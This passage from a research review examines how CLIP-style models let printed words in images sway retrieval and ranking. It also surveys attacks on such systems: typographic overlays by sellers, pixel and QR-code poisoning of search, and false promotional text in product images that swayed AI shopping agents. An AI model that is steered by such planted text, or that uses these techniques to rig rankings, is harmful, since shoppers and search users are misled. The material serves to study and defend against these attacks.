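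Removing the text also has a drawback. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, a related model that can caption pictures and answer questions about them. They then trained it further for retrieval on COCO's everyday photographs and on TextCaps, whose captions depend on reading text in the picture. The figures are Recall@1 for finding a picture from its caption.

| Training pictures | COCO | TextCaps |
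| --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 48.91% | 56.34% |
| No pictures with text | 49.96% | 31.83% |
| Only pictures with text | 42.89% | 70.10% |
| Score fell by at least 0.3 when all text was erased | 26.64% | 60.11% |

A model trained on pictures without text scored about one point higher on COCO than one trained on a random selection, but more than 24 points lower on TextCaps. That makes it a poor choice for a search engine whose users look for signs, packaging or screenshots. Too much emphasis on reading doesn't help these users either, since the model in the last row did worse on both collections than the one trained on all kinds of pictures with text. Lin and colleagues also tried one of the proposed remedies, training a full CLIP model on 100 million text-free pictures.

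### Models that read by design

For CLIP, reading was a side effect. Other researchers have built it in by turning the text itself into pictures.

In *CLIPPO*, Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby (2022) replaced CLIP's two encoders with one vision transformer and kept the contrastive loss. They drew each caption on a blank image in a plain font and passed it through the same network as the photograph. Because the model needs no tokenizer, the program that splits text into subwords, it can handle many languages more easily. After further training, it can also answer a question drawn across the top of a photograph.

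This worked about as well as the usual two-encoder design. CLIPPO, with 93 million parameters, reached a text-to-image Recall@1 of 30.1% on COCO and 57.3% on Flickr30K. A two-encoder model with 203 million parameters, trained on the same data, reached 31.3% and 59.4%. Tschannen and colleagues also mention that CLIP-style models pick up basic OCR abilities from web captions, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' account.

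CLIPPO turns the search query "cat" into a picture of the word "cat". If the gallery contains an identical picture, the encoder gives both the same embedding, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1 and no photograph of a cat can score higher. A picture of the word in different lettering wouldn't match perfectly, but it could still have an advantage over photographs because CLIPPO has a modality gap, meaning that its embeddings of captions and photographs form two separate clusters. If the encoder treats the picture as a caption, its embedding would land in the same cluster as the query. It is uncertain how often this happens with real signs and labels, and in classification tests CLIPPO was no easier to mislead with written words than comparable models.

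Tschannen and colleagues brought the two clusters together by also training on pairs of consecutive sentences. When these pairs made up a quarter of the training data, the model improved at language understanding, but its Recall@1 on COCO fell from 30.1% to 26.7%.

A November 2026 system called RenderEmbed takes the idea further. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel as the Common Language*, draw every query and every item in the gallery on a canvas, whether it consists of text, a picture or both. Each part gets its own card, with a header that marks it as query or candidate and as text or image. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) turns the canvas into 16 vectors. To score an item d for a query q, the system finds the item's best match for each query vector and adds up the results:

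s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

where qᵢ and dⱼ are the vectors of the query and the item, scaled to length one.

The training teaches the model to distinguish changes in content from changes in presentation. In one exercise, the researchers replace the text or picture in a correct result but keep the layout, and the model learns to score the altered version lower. In the other, they redraw the same content with a different font, color scheme or arrangement, and the model learns to rank items in the same order as before.

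On MMEB, a benchmark of 36 tasks that include retrieval, classification and answering questions about pictures, RenderEmbed's first result was correct 70.8% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier system built on the same vision-language model. In a smaller comparison that used a quarter of the training data, accuracy was 68.6% with the inputs rendered as images and 67.5% with text left as text. Rendering also made encoding a query 21% slower and encoding a gallery item 40% slower.

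A system that receives both its queries and its documents as text drawn as images has to match writing with writing. Whether the query-word shortcut is a defect in this system depends on what the user is looking for. When the gallery consists of scanned reports, a page that displays the query words is often the right result, and a model that ignored them would be useless. But when a user types "cat" to find photographs of cats, a card with the word "cat" on it is still the wrong first result.

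RenderEmbed's headers might help, because they distinguish text supplied as text from words in a photograph. But a photo of a mug with "cat" on it goes on an image card, just like a photo of a cat, and neither training exercise specifically teaches the model to discount the lettering. Yuan and colleagues report no test with misleading words inside pictures.

Another of their experiments gives some reason for concern. They trained four versions of a text search, using either ordinary or drawn text for the queries and for the passages. Ordinary text for both worked best, beating drawn text for both by 1.6 points in Recall@5. But when the queries were drawn, drawn passages worked better than ordinary ones. The gallery had no photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a drawn query also favors a picture of a word over a picture of the thing it names.

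## What retrieval benchmarks show and miss

A search system could rank word images above photographs and still do well on Flickr30K and COCO, the two standard tests of text-to-image search, because their galleries contain very few word images. Mafla and colleagues ran a text detector over both collections and found text in 3,338 of Flickr30K's 31,783 pictures (11%) and 15,844 of COCO's 123,287 (13%). In LAION-2B, more than half of the pictures contain text.

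### Why caption queries rarely expose the shortcut

The shortcut makes a search fail only if a picture that displays the query's words but doesn't show what they name outscores the right picture. At COCO's rate of pictures with text, about 640 of its 5,000 test pictures would contain any. Very few of those are likely to display a particular query word without also showing what it names.

When a caption does include a word written in its picture, the match usually favors the right answer. For example, one COCO photo shows a packet labeled as a gummy hot dog, and its captions use the same words. A system that finds this photo by reading the label gets full credit, so the shortcut can raise a benchmark score.

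Mafla and colleagues found that captions mostly leave out the text in a picture. The same is true for the pictures in TextCaps, which all contain text. When other annotators described 6,653 of them without instructions to use the text, only 512 pictures got a description that used any of it.

Caption queries are also long, so a sign reading "bus" matches only a small part of "A school bus parked outside of a building", though it matches all of the query "bus". The literature review in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* reports that CLIP does worse on broad concepts, concepts rare in its training data, and words that don't evoke a mental image. Images of the query word may do the most harm in these searches. If no photograph scores well for "justice", a poster with the word on it needs a lower score to rank first.

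### Galleries that contain a lot of text

A direct test would add pictures of each written query word to a gallery of ordinary photographs and measure how far the images that show what the word means drop in the ranking. A literature search found no study that does this. The failure did occur in PicCollage's trial, but that trial was informal, and the galleries in Torralba and colleagues' spelling tests contained only pictures of text strings.

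In *Needle in a case*, Faber, Żurek and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP as a tool for criminal investigators. Their gallery of 82,538 pictures included 6,992 memes and 5,800 screenshots of emails. They ran 33 queries with ViT-B/32. For a query with K correct pictures, they counted how many appeared among the first K results.

The average share was 38% for queries about relationships between objects, such as "gun in a holster", and 59% for detailed descriptions, such as "a red sedan car". Results for individual queries ranged from 5,551 of the 5,800 correct pictures found for "screenshot of an email" to none of 14 for "man holding a rifle". Faber and colleagues think CLIP probably saw too few rifles in training.

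Retrieval benchmarks don't sort wrong results by cause, so memes that display a query word may account for many of the errors or almost none. In one search, the query "screenshot of Messenger" returned screenshots of WhatsApp, though they scored lower than they did for a WhatsApp query. More attention to names might have prevented this error.

### Sticky notes in 1,162 photographs

The largest body of evidence about misleading words in real photographs comes from classification. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. They also made two more versions of each photograph, one with the writing painted over in the color of the note and one with the same word printed in its place in a plain font. The scene is the same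 in all three, so a difference in a model's answers comes from the writing.

Each model chose between two labels, the object and the word on the note, by cosine similarity. Across 99 models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with the handwritten word than with the blank note, and 36 points lower with the printed word. These drops varied widely between models.

| Image encoder | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
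| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.47% | 60.81% | 33.59% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.14% | 40.14% | 26.61% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.45% | 74.68% | 56.16% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.05% | 62.53% | 48.23% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, unfiltered | 98.02% | 88.72% | 81.65% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered by CLIP score | 98.54% | 71.15% | 62.53% |
| ViT-B/16 (SigLIP) | WebLI | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% |
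| ViT-B/32 | CommonPool, small sample | 74.68% | 74.25% | 73.99% |

Two ViT-B/16 models were trained on CommonPool, a large pool of picture-caption pairs from the web. The one trained only on pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored highly was 17.6 points less accurate on the handwritten notes. Both training sets came from the same pool, so this is better evidence than the comparison of LAION-2B with CC12M that filtering by CLIP score makes a model more sensitive to written words.

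The last row shows that a small drop in accuracy may not mean a model is good at ignoring written words. That model lost almost no accuracy when the notes had words on them, but it was also wrong about a quarter of the time when the notes were blank. Its accuracy probably held up only because it had never learned to recognize written words.

Models with smaller patches were generally easier to mislead, while the number of parameters made no noticeable difference. Accuracy also fell as the notes got larger. In Lin and colleagues' erasing test on web pictures, larger lettering didn't usually have a larger effect, but that test measured a similarity score rather than wrong choices of label.

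Printed words were a fair substitute for handwriting. Among models that were more than 90% accurate with blank notes, the handwritten word beat the object label in 359 pictures on average, and the printed word also did so in 341 of those. The printed word beat the label in another 154 pictures where the handwritten word did not, so experiments with printed words somewhat overstate the effect of handwriting.

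CLIP can also respond more to what a written word says than to the color of its ink. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used the Stroop test from psychology, in which the name of one color appears in another color. CLIP chose the right label for 88 of 90 pictures when the labels had the form "The text says X", but for only 18 of 90 when they had the form "Written in X color".

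### From a changed label to a changed rank

SCAM shows that a written word can change which of two labels is closer to a picture. Suppose the picture x shows a clock next to a blank note, and someone writes "taxi" on the note. The answer changes if

Δ(taxi) − Δ(clock) > s(clock, x) − s(taxi, x)

where Δ is the change that the writing makes to each score. A rise in the score for "taxi" can satisfy this inequality, and so can a fall in the score for "clock". The two have different consequences for search, as these illustrative scores show.

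| Picture | Score for "clock" | Score for "taxi" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clock, blank note | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Clock, note reading "taxi" (mostly a rise) | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Clock, note reading "taxi" (mostly a fall) | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Photo of a taxi | 0.17 | 0.28 |

SCAM would count both versions of the lettered clock as the same error. In the first version, the clock outranks a real taxi in a search for "taxi", which is the query-word shortcut. In the second, it ranks well below the taxi, and the main problem is that a search for "clock" may miss it. Lin and colleagues' erasing test suggests that matching words do raise scores, so the clock's score for "taxi" probably rises, but SCAM's accuracy figures don't show by how much.

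A model can also pass SCAM's test on an image of a clock with "taxi" written on it by scoring "clock" slightly higher than "taxi", yet still rank that image above every image of a taxi in a search for "taxi". Still, a model whose accuracy on SCAM drops by 60 points is clearly a riskier choice for a search engine than one whose accuracy drops by 10.

SCAM's pictures also differ from a plain card with a word on it because each contains a real object that competes with the writing. Its matched photographs would still make a ranking test fairly easy to run. A researcher could put them in a gallery with photographs of the things the 206 words name, search for each word, and compare the ranks of the versions with and without the writing.

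### Models that mostly ignored the notes

Tschannen and colleagues report a much milder effect in their paper on CLIPPO. They tested CLIPPO and two CLIP-style baselines on an older collection of sticky-note photographs by Torralba and colleagues. The models chose the object over the word on the note in 85.0% to 93.8% of cases. Westerhoff and colleagues count only 180 pictures of 20 objects in this collection, so the differences between the models amount to a few pictures.

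Tschannen and colleagues also printed a random wrong label on ImageNet pictures. Accuracy fell by 7.0 to 7.5 points when the label was in the middle of the picture and by 1.2 to 2.3 points when it was at the top or bottom. CLIPPO lost only 1.2 points when the label was at the top, where its own captions appear in training. They suggest that the model may distinguish text in a scene from text that it receives as input.

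The training data probably explains much of this apparent contradiction with SCAM. Tschannen and colleagues trained all three models on WebLI, Google's collection of 10 billion web pictures. In SCAM, the models trained on WebLI were also among the more resistant, choosing the object in 81% to 90% of the pictures with handwritten notes, compared with 32% to 61% for OpenAI's nine CLIP models.

The WebLI models in SCAM were all SigLIP models, which use a different training loss from CLIP's. When both kinds had the same training data, SigLIP scored about 7 points higher than CLIP, so the loss may explain part of the difference. But Tschannen and colleagues used CLIP's loss and still got resistant models, which suggests that the data matters. They translated WebLI's foreign-language captions into English, which may have contributed. A translated caption no longer repeats the words printed in its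 picture, so the model benefits less from learning to read them.

Results for OpenAI's CLIP are therefore weak evidence about models trained on other data, including the embedding models that search providers can now rent. The literature search found no test of the shortcut in any embedding model released in 2026. In *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?*, however, Dutta and Kanungo (2026) tested image retrieval on Flickr30K with Google's Gemini Embedding 2, released in March 2026, and Amazon Nova 2, from late 2025. Each of the 1,000 caption queries had 25 candidate pictures, the correct one and the 24 others whose captions were most similar to the query.

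Gemini Embedding 2 did about as well as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two language models that were given all 25 pictures at once. Amazon Nova 2 scored 13.1 points lower than Gemini Embedding 2 on Recall@1. The way candidates are selected makes this a hard test of scene understanding, but it tends to exclude images that show the query word as text. A photo of a shop sign reading "dog", captioned "A man walks past a shop", would hardly ever be a candidate for a query about a dog.

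Language models that process images directly may be less prone to the shortcut. On SCAM's handwritten notes, GPT-4o lost 2.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2. But such models are far too slow to search a whole gallery. Dutta and Kanungo's language models took 6,100 and 9,415 seconds to rank the candidates for 1,000 queries, while Gemini Embedding 2 took 0.66 seconds with its embeddings computed in advance.

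### When text helps find the right picture

Mafla and colleagues built a benchmark for the opposite case, in which the text in a picture is useful evidence. One of its two test sets, CTC-1K, contains 1,000 COCO pictures whose text shares at least one word with a caption. The other, CTC-5K, adds 4,000 pictures whose text shares no words with their captions.

Their simplest method computes one score from the picture's appearance and another from its text, and adds them with fixed weights:

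s = 0.8 · s(appearance) + 0.2 · s(text)

They also trained a network, STARNet, to combine the two kinds of evidence. A later system, *ViSTA* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2022), uses OCR to read the text in a picture and passes information between that text and the image patches through a shared token. For pictures without text, it uses the image patches alone. The table gives Recall@1 for finding a picture from its caption.

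| System | CTC-1K | CTC-5K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance only | 24.1% | 14.2% |
| Text only | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Fixed weights | 26.5% | 12.9% |
| STARNet | 31.5% | 17.1% |
| ViSTA without text | 34.6% | not reported |
| ViSTA with text | 36.7% | 20.0% |

Adding the text with fixed weights raised the score by 2.4 points on CTC-1K but lowered it by 1.3 points on CTC-5K. So even in a gallery where every picture contains text, a constant bonus for matching words can lower the overall score if most captions don't mention the words. STARNet did better on both sets, but it also had more training data than the appearance-only model, so its lead doesn't measure the value of the text by itself.

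ViSTA provides the cleanest comparison because it tests the same system with and without access to the text in the pictures. On CTC-1K, using that text improved text-to-image search by 2.1 points and the reverse task, finding a caption for a picture, by 5.5 points. The 8.4-point improvement highlighted in the paper is over a different system, STARNet, in the reverse task. A gain of 2.1 points is modest for a test set in which every picture shares a word with one of its captions.

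These systems got their text from OCR or human annotations. CLIP can already read to some extent, so it could gain less from added text. In the bachelor's thesis *Does text matter?*, Sassoon (2023) added OCR text to CLIP, and the combination only occasionally beat plain CLIP on pictures that contain text.

A system that puts too much weight on matching words can still score well on CTC-1K, because the right picture always contains text that at least one of its captions repeats. Testing whether a system can both use text in pictures and avoid the shortcut would take a gallery in which matching words leads to the right picture for some queries and a wrong one for others.

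### Screenshots that rank below irrelevant documents

In some galleries CLIP seems to have the opposite bias, ranking pictures of relevant text too low. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced a growing share of a collection of text documents with screenshots of the same text. CLIP's text encoder embedded the documents, and its image encoder embedded the screenshots. Because the content stayed the same, an ideal system would have done equally well at every stage.

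NDCG@10 rates the first ten results from 0 to 1, giving more credit for relevant results near the top. CLIP scored 0.22 when every item was text, 0.02 when 99% were screenshots, and 0.36 when every item was a screenshot. At 99%, a gallery of 1,000 items still has ten text documents, enough to fill the first ten places whether or not they are relevant.

The modality gap causes the U-shaped curve. It puts a typed query closer to the documents than to the screenshots, so even an irrelevant document can outscore a relevant screenshot. To check this, Li and colleagues gave every screenshot a score of zero, and the results followed nearly the same curve.

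This bias depends on which encoder processed an item, whereas the query-word shortcut arises among items that all went through the image encoder. Treat each picture embedding as v = u + g, where u depends on the picture and g is an offset that all pictures share. For a query t,

t · v = t · u + t · g

The last term is the same for every picture, so it can't make a card reading "cat" rank above a photo of a cat. It matters only when the gallery also contains text documents, whose embeddings lack the offset. The low ranks of the screenshots also suggest that CLIP places a picture full of writing among its image embeddings rather than its text embeddings.

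Li and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the average picture embedding from every picture embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding. This flattened the U-shaped curve and raised NDCG@10 by up to 26 points on their benchmark of mixed galleries. It would probably do little about the shortcut in a gallery of pictures alone, because it subtracts the same average from the card and the photo, and the card keeps whatever advantage it gained from matching the letters of the query.

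## How words printed on product images change their rank

The query-word shortcut has more chances to affect rankings in product catalogs than in Flickr30K or COCO, because many sellers add titles, slogans and offers to their photos. Text added on top of an existing picture is called an overlay. Jenq and Shen (2025), in *Turning Adversaries into Allies*, tested how much accurate overlays improve product search. A literature search found no equivalent test with false overlays, so the evidence on whether sellers could abuse them comes partly from other kinds of ranking.

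### Titles on sneakers, handbags and trading cards

Each query in this test was a listing with a photo and a title, and human annotators had matched it to one product in the catalog. The three catalogs came from a large e-commerce platform and contained 139,567 sneakers, 48,075 handbags and 400,683 NBA trading cards. Each catalog had between 1,127 and 2,000 queries.

Jenq and Shen wrote each listing's title across its photo in the largest lettering that would fit, then embedded the result. They did this to both query and catalog photos. If a listing's text was too long for the text encoder, a language model shortened it first. Shoppers would never see the lettering, because the system needs the altered copy only to compute an embedding.

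Of the six image encoders, four were trained on images paired with text (CLIP's ViT-L/14, Perception Encoder, SigLIP and SigLIP 2) and two on images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3). The table gives Acc@1, the share of queries for which the right product ranked first, before and after adding the titles. Here the system compared only image embeddings.

| Image encoder | Sneakers | Handbags | Trading cards |
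| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 21.85% → 27.90% | 4.50% → 8.10% | 16.24% → 20.94% |
| Perception Encoder | 52.72% → 71.80% | 8.70% → 18.20% | 46.94% → 54.84% |
| SigLIP | 45.47% → 75.23% | 12.45% → 29.10% | 55.90% → 67.61% |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.00% → 66.36% | 12.50% → 23.90% | 47.47% → 59.54% |
| DINOv2 | 3.58% → 3.52% | 6.45% → 6.95% | 27.60% → 29.64% |
| DINOv3 | 16.16% → 17.52% | 8.90% → 7.50% | 39.75% → 40.99% |

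Printing the title on the product photo helped every encoder trained with text, in every catalog. SigLIP gained almost 30 points on sneakers. It scored 75.23% using only photos with printed titles, close to the 76.84% it reached with plain photos and separately embedded titles, so the image encoder got most of the title's benefit from the printed words.

Printing the same string across the middle of two pictures also makes them more visually similar, even for an encoder that can't read. The DINO results suggest that this contributes little, since none changed by more than about two points. DINOv2 matched sneakers so poorly that its sneaker result is not very informative. DINOv3's trading card result is a better control, since it started at almost 40% and rose only 1.2 points.

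SigLIP gained much more than CLIP, even though SigLIP models were harder to mislead in the SCAM benchmark. Both results can hold because an embedding can encode a title in enough detail to match another copy of it and still lie closer to the name of the pictured object. The SigLIP version in this test also takes images 384 pixels wide, which probably keeps long titles more legible.

The gains were much smaller when the system also embedded the title as ordinary text and added the two embeddings together, because the text embedding already provided most of the overlay's benefit. In that setup, printing the title on the photo raised Acc@1 by 0.9 to 5.3 points for CLIP, Perception Encoder and SigLIP, depending on the catalog.

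SigLIP 2 behaved differently. With text embeddings added, its Acc@1 on sneakers fell from 64.40% on plain photos to 46.07% on photos with titles printed on them. In the other two catalogs, it did worse with text embeddings than without them, even on plain photos. Jenq and Shen suspect its training method is the cause but have no firm explanation. Their claim of consistent improvement holds only for the four encoders trained with text, and only when the system compares image embeddings alone.

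Font size mattered most among the design choices tested. The lettering was set at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the largest size that fit. With SigLIP, accuracy differed by up to 15 points between sizes when the system used image embeddings alone, and by much less when it also used the title as text. A long title at a quarter of the available size is probably too small to read, which may be why size mattered more here than in Lin and colleagues' erasing test. Varying the text's color (five options) or position (three options) made little difference, except that CLIP did better with text in the center than at the top or bottom.

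### From matching listings to typed queries

Searching with a typed query means comparing text with images, and Jenq and Shen report only one example of that comparison. For a photo of Nike sneakers, CLIP's similarity between the photo and its title rose from 0.1328 to 0.1535 when the title was printed on the photo. This gain of 0.0207 is smaller than the average of 0.035 that matching words contributed in Lin and colleagues' test, but it comes from a single photo chosen to illustrate the method.

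The main experiment also gives only indirect evidence about typed queries, because both pictures had titles printed on them, while in an ordinary text search only the catalog photo does. Lemesle and colleagues found that printing the same word on different pictures makes their embeddings more alike. Two listings for the same sneaker have similar titles, so printing those titles on both pictures may have had the same effect.

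All the titles were also accurate. An accurate title brings a photo's embedding closer to that of the right query, and adding one to every photo gives no seller a special advantage. The results show that printed words can change an embedding enough to reorder a large catalog, but not how often a false label would get a product to the top.

### What a seller can change

Online shops can rarely photograph their whole catalog, so they rely on sellers for pictures. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, a 2020 paper, identified this as a weakness because whoever supplies the picture can alter it to raise the item's rank. In *C3H*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe close to the weakest attacker of this kind, a seller who can edit the text and photo of one listing but cannot test the ranking system or change the encoders, other sellers' listings or what shoppers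 type.

A seller can make a product photo rank higher for a query by overlaying the query's words on it, which moves the photo's embedding closer to the query's. Working out which pixels to change would normally require the model's weights or many trial searches. With an overlay, the seller only has to guess what shoppers type, because the encoder has learned from web captions to place a picture of a word near the same word as text. The approach doesn't depend on one particular model, as misleading words reduced accuracy on average across the 99 models in SCAM.

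Sellers have used popular search terms this way in titles before. *Images Don't Lie* (2015), a paper on search at the online marketplace Etsy, shows results for "wedding dress" that were plainly not wedding dresses but had the phrase in their titles. It notes that sellers write their own descriptions and have a reason to include popular terms, and it proposes using photos as additional evidence, partly because a photo can show that a title is wrong. An image encoder that recognizes printed words could weaken this check, because a seller could put "wedding dress" on the photo too.

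### When a small gain moves an item many places

An item's rank is one more than the number of items that score higher. If an overlay raises an item's score from s to s + Δ, then

places gained = number of other items with scores between s and s + Δ

The effect of a given Δ on an item's rank depends on how many competitors score just above it. Suppose a catalog has 100,000 products, and their scores for one query follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02. An overlay adds 0.02 to one product's score, about as much as in the sneaker example.

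| Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 50,001 | 0.22 | 15,867 |
| 0.24 | 2,276 | 0.26 | 136 |
| 0.26 | 136 | 0.28 | 4 |

The first item passes more than 34,000 products but is still far below anything a shopper would see, while the last passes only 132 and reaches the top of the first page. If the scores were spread twice as widely, the same gain would take the item in 136th place only to 24th. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and the gain would raise an item's rank very little if the best matches scored well above everything else.

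CLIP-type models commonly produce scores within a narrow range. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) suggests that low similarity between images and their correct captions helps explain why a few specially chosen words were enough to push a planted text to the top of image-to-text search results.

An item that already resembles what the query names also needs a smaller increase in similarity to rank highly. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, printed single words on ImageNet photos and found that a word changed CLIP's answer more often when its text embedding was already close to the photo's embedding. They tested classification, where a small shift is enough to swap two close labels, but ranking also compares similarity scores, which suggests a similar effect. A handbag falsely labeled with a more expensive material is probably a more realistic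 problem for a shop than one labeled "bicycle".

### Visible words in a video recommender

The closest evidence on rank comes from short videos. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated a platform that recommends new videos before anyone has watched them. The platform ranks each video by how well a vector computed from its cover and title matches a vector for the user's viewing history. A simulated creator tried to promote videos to people with unrelated interests, such as a cooking video to gaming fans. The creator could add a caption to the cover and hashtags to the title, among other edits, and test up to 200 variants against the system's scores.

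With CLIP embeddings, the best edits raised a video's rank by an average of 34.3 percentile points, or about 6,800 places in a catalog of 19,738 videos. The share of the target audience who had the video in their top 500 recommendations rose from 1.1% to 17.0%. In a pilot test, captions and hashtags were the most effective single edits, each raising the rank by 15 to 20 points.

However, the same search with random words in the captions and hashtags gained 26.3 points, so at most the remaining 8.0 came from choosing words that suited the audience. Most of the gain came from finding a visible edit that happened to work on the recommender, regardless of its wording. Exact words should matter more in a text search, because an overlay can match the letters in a query, while a viewing history has no letters to match.

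The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the cover's text through the image encoder, because the recommender also received that text from an OCR program, along with the title and hashtags as ordinary text. On a set of 100 videos, blurring the text on the covers reduced the gain only from 33.2 to 29.6 points with SigLIP embeddings, so the title and hashtags could produce most of the gain on their own.

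Adding words didn't always help. In the SigLIP version of the same system, when honest creators repeated a video's own title on its cover, its rank fell by 8.5 points among people who had commented on it. A seller who adds an overlay without being able to test it can therefore lose places. But an edit that Wang, Cao and colleagues chose using a substitute model, without ever querying the real one, still gained 24.0 points. The study ran offline and had no second ranking stage, which large platforms often use.

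### Attacks that change pixels

Much of the research on manipulating image rankings concerns pixel changes that people would overlook or find meaningless. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the score and changes the picture accordingly. These attacks can be very effective when the attacker has the model's weights.

Hu, Chen and Li (2022), in *Towards Making a Trojan-horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval*, tested a Trojan-horse attack on CLIP-based search. They put QR codes on advertising images and altered the codes, keeping them scannable, so that CLIP placed the ads near a chosen word, such as "cow". The table shows how often at least one planted ad appeared in the first ten results for a query containing the word.

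| Model used for search | Weights the attacker had | Flickr30K | COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | The same model's | 97.2% | 82.3% |
| CLIP trained further on the collection | The same model's | 77.1% | 44.9% |
| CLIP trained further on the collection | Original CLIP's only | 18.5% | 7.8% |

The attack lost most of its effect when the search model differed even moderately from the attacker's. A seller would usually face at least that much difference, because shops don't publish their ranking models.

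The processing a platform applies to uploaded pictures can also undo this kind of attack. In a simulation by Wang, Cao and colleagues, a pixel attack designed with full access to the model put videos among the first 500 recommendations for 91.5% of the target audience. That figure fell to 0.6% after the platform compressed, resized and sometimes cropped the upload. A caption large enough for people to read survives the same processing, so adding words, though cruder than changing pixels, is more practical for someone without access to the model.

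Some product rankers are vision-language models that read a short list of listings and put them in order. In *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked one with full access to its weights, using lists of ten Amazon products. Altering the pixels of a product's image raised the product by an average of 1.30 places, adding specially written text raised it by 0.73, and doing both raised it by 2.25. Asking commercial AI tools to improve the description and photo raised it by 0.30. This last method is the closest to what an ordinary seller might do, but the edits weren't designed to test the effect of words printed on images.

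Search over document screenshots is also vulnerable. In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) added one altered screenshot to a collection, and it appeared in the top ten results for 41.9% of queries in one system, DSE, and 26.4% in another, ColPali. The attacker again needed the model's weights. These systems are designed for pages full of text, so a poisoned page is a different problem from text a seller adds to a product photo.

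Guan and colleagues show that a seller may not need model weights, test searches or added words to promote an item. They used public CLIP models to choose how to crop and brighten pictures and which title words to delete or reorder. In a recommender built on a language model, the share of users who saw the promoted item among their first 20 results rose from 0% to about 27% for short videos and to between 3% and 6% for beauty products. These averages cover only nine videos and 14 beauty products. Edits like these look like normal product photography, and three automatic filters failed to stop them.

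### What limits a seller

Shoppers can see both the overlay and the product, so they can tell that a handbag labeled "wedding dress" is a handbag. A prominent label can also make a photo less appealing. Nordqvist (2026), in *Large text can make busy social images less engaging, study finds*, reports on research in the *Journal of Marketing* that linked large text in the center of images suggesting movement to lower engagement. That research covered social media posts, so it is weak evidence about a plain photo of a handbag.

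Shoppers are also used to text on product photos. *Creative4U* (2025) describes a system for choosing advertising images. Text that matches the query counts in an image's favor, and the other criteria include whether the image states product information, selling points and promises such as free returns. Such text is therefore not suspicious in itself, and a seller who exaggerates slightly would be hard to distinguish from one who simply advertises.

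The visibility of added text matters less when software does the shopping. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested AI agents that chose between three packages of Diet Pepsi. When the researchers added false promotional text to the picture of the least popular package and left the rest of the page unchanged, the agents chose it 76.67% of the time, up from 10%. When the package also had a low rating, they chose it 23.33% of the time. This small test involved agents reading a page rather than embedding search, but it suggests that other product information can offset much of the picture's effect.

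Shops also use a lot of other information to rank products. *Beyond Text* notes that large e-commerce search systems mostly match the query with product descriptions. *Semantic-enhanced Modality-asymmetric Retrieval for Online E-commerce Search* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, uses pictures to supplement the text. *MMRM* (2026), also from JD.com, combines pictures and text with signals from shoppers' behavior. If shoppers ignore a mislabeled product, these signals could lower its rank, although a new listing has no such history yet.

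Overlays produced smaller gains in Jenq and Shen's combined embeddings, which also used titles as text. Because those overlays repeated the titles, the result does not confirm that other signals weaken an overlay. A false overlay would add something new, and its effect would depend on how much weight the system gives to the photo and whether the seller has put the same false words in the title.

Shops can also set rules for pictures, and JD.com has worked on promotional overlays in particular. *Understanding Image Quality and Trust in Peer-to-Peer Marketplaces* (2018) reports that Google Merchant Center, where shops upload listings for Google, advised sellers to show the product clearly on a solid white or transparent background. The paper also found that photo quality helped predict sales, which gives sellers their own reason to keep photos uncluttered. A ban on all lettering would be hard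 to apply because many products have brand names and package labels.

### Evidence from live search

Searches of news coverage and research papers found no documented case in which words added to a picture changed its rank in a live search engine or online shop. The sellers in the Etsy example did use popular search terms, but they put them in titles. Marketers have become interested in how AI systems interpret pictures. Jessier (2026), in *Your images have a new job in AI search*, advises website owners on what these systems detect and miss, but this advice is not evidence that adding words to a picture improves its rank.

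*Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021) describes a test on JD SnapShop, a live image search where shoppers upload a photo to find similar products. With about 200 trial searches, the researchers found barely visible changes to the uploaded photo that put five of the resulting products in an order they had chosen. Microsoft's Bing was less sensitive to such changes. In both cases, the researchers altered the shopper's photo, which a seller doesn't control.

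The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that overlays don't affect live rankings, because outsiders can't easily tell when they do. An overlay that raises a product's rank looks the same as one that only advertises it, and a higher rank could also come from a new title, a lower price or better sales. A search provider could measure the effect by erasing the overlays from a sample of its product photos, embedding the edited photos and comparing the two rankings for the same queries.

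## Correcting the query

A search provider can try to weaken the query-word shortcut by changing the query's embedding without changing the stored picture embeddings. *GRAPE* (2025), a paper on rewriting search queries, gives the main reason for this approach: retraining the encoders means re-embedding the whole gallery and redeploying the system. Re-embedding takes minutes for 70,000 pictures, but a large marketplace may have many millions. Changing the query takes almost no computation, whatever the gallery's size.

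### PicCollage's textness vector

PicCollage encountered the shortcut while testing CLIP on its own content. Its blog post compares pictures of the word "Cat", the word "Gat" and a real cat. For the query "cat", both pictures of words scored higher than the picture of the real cat.

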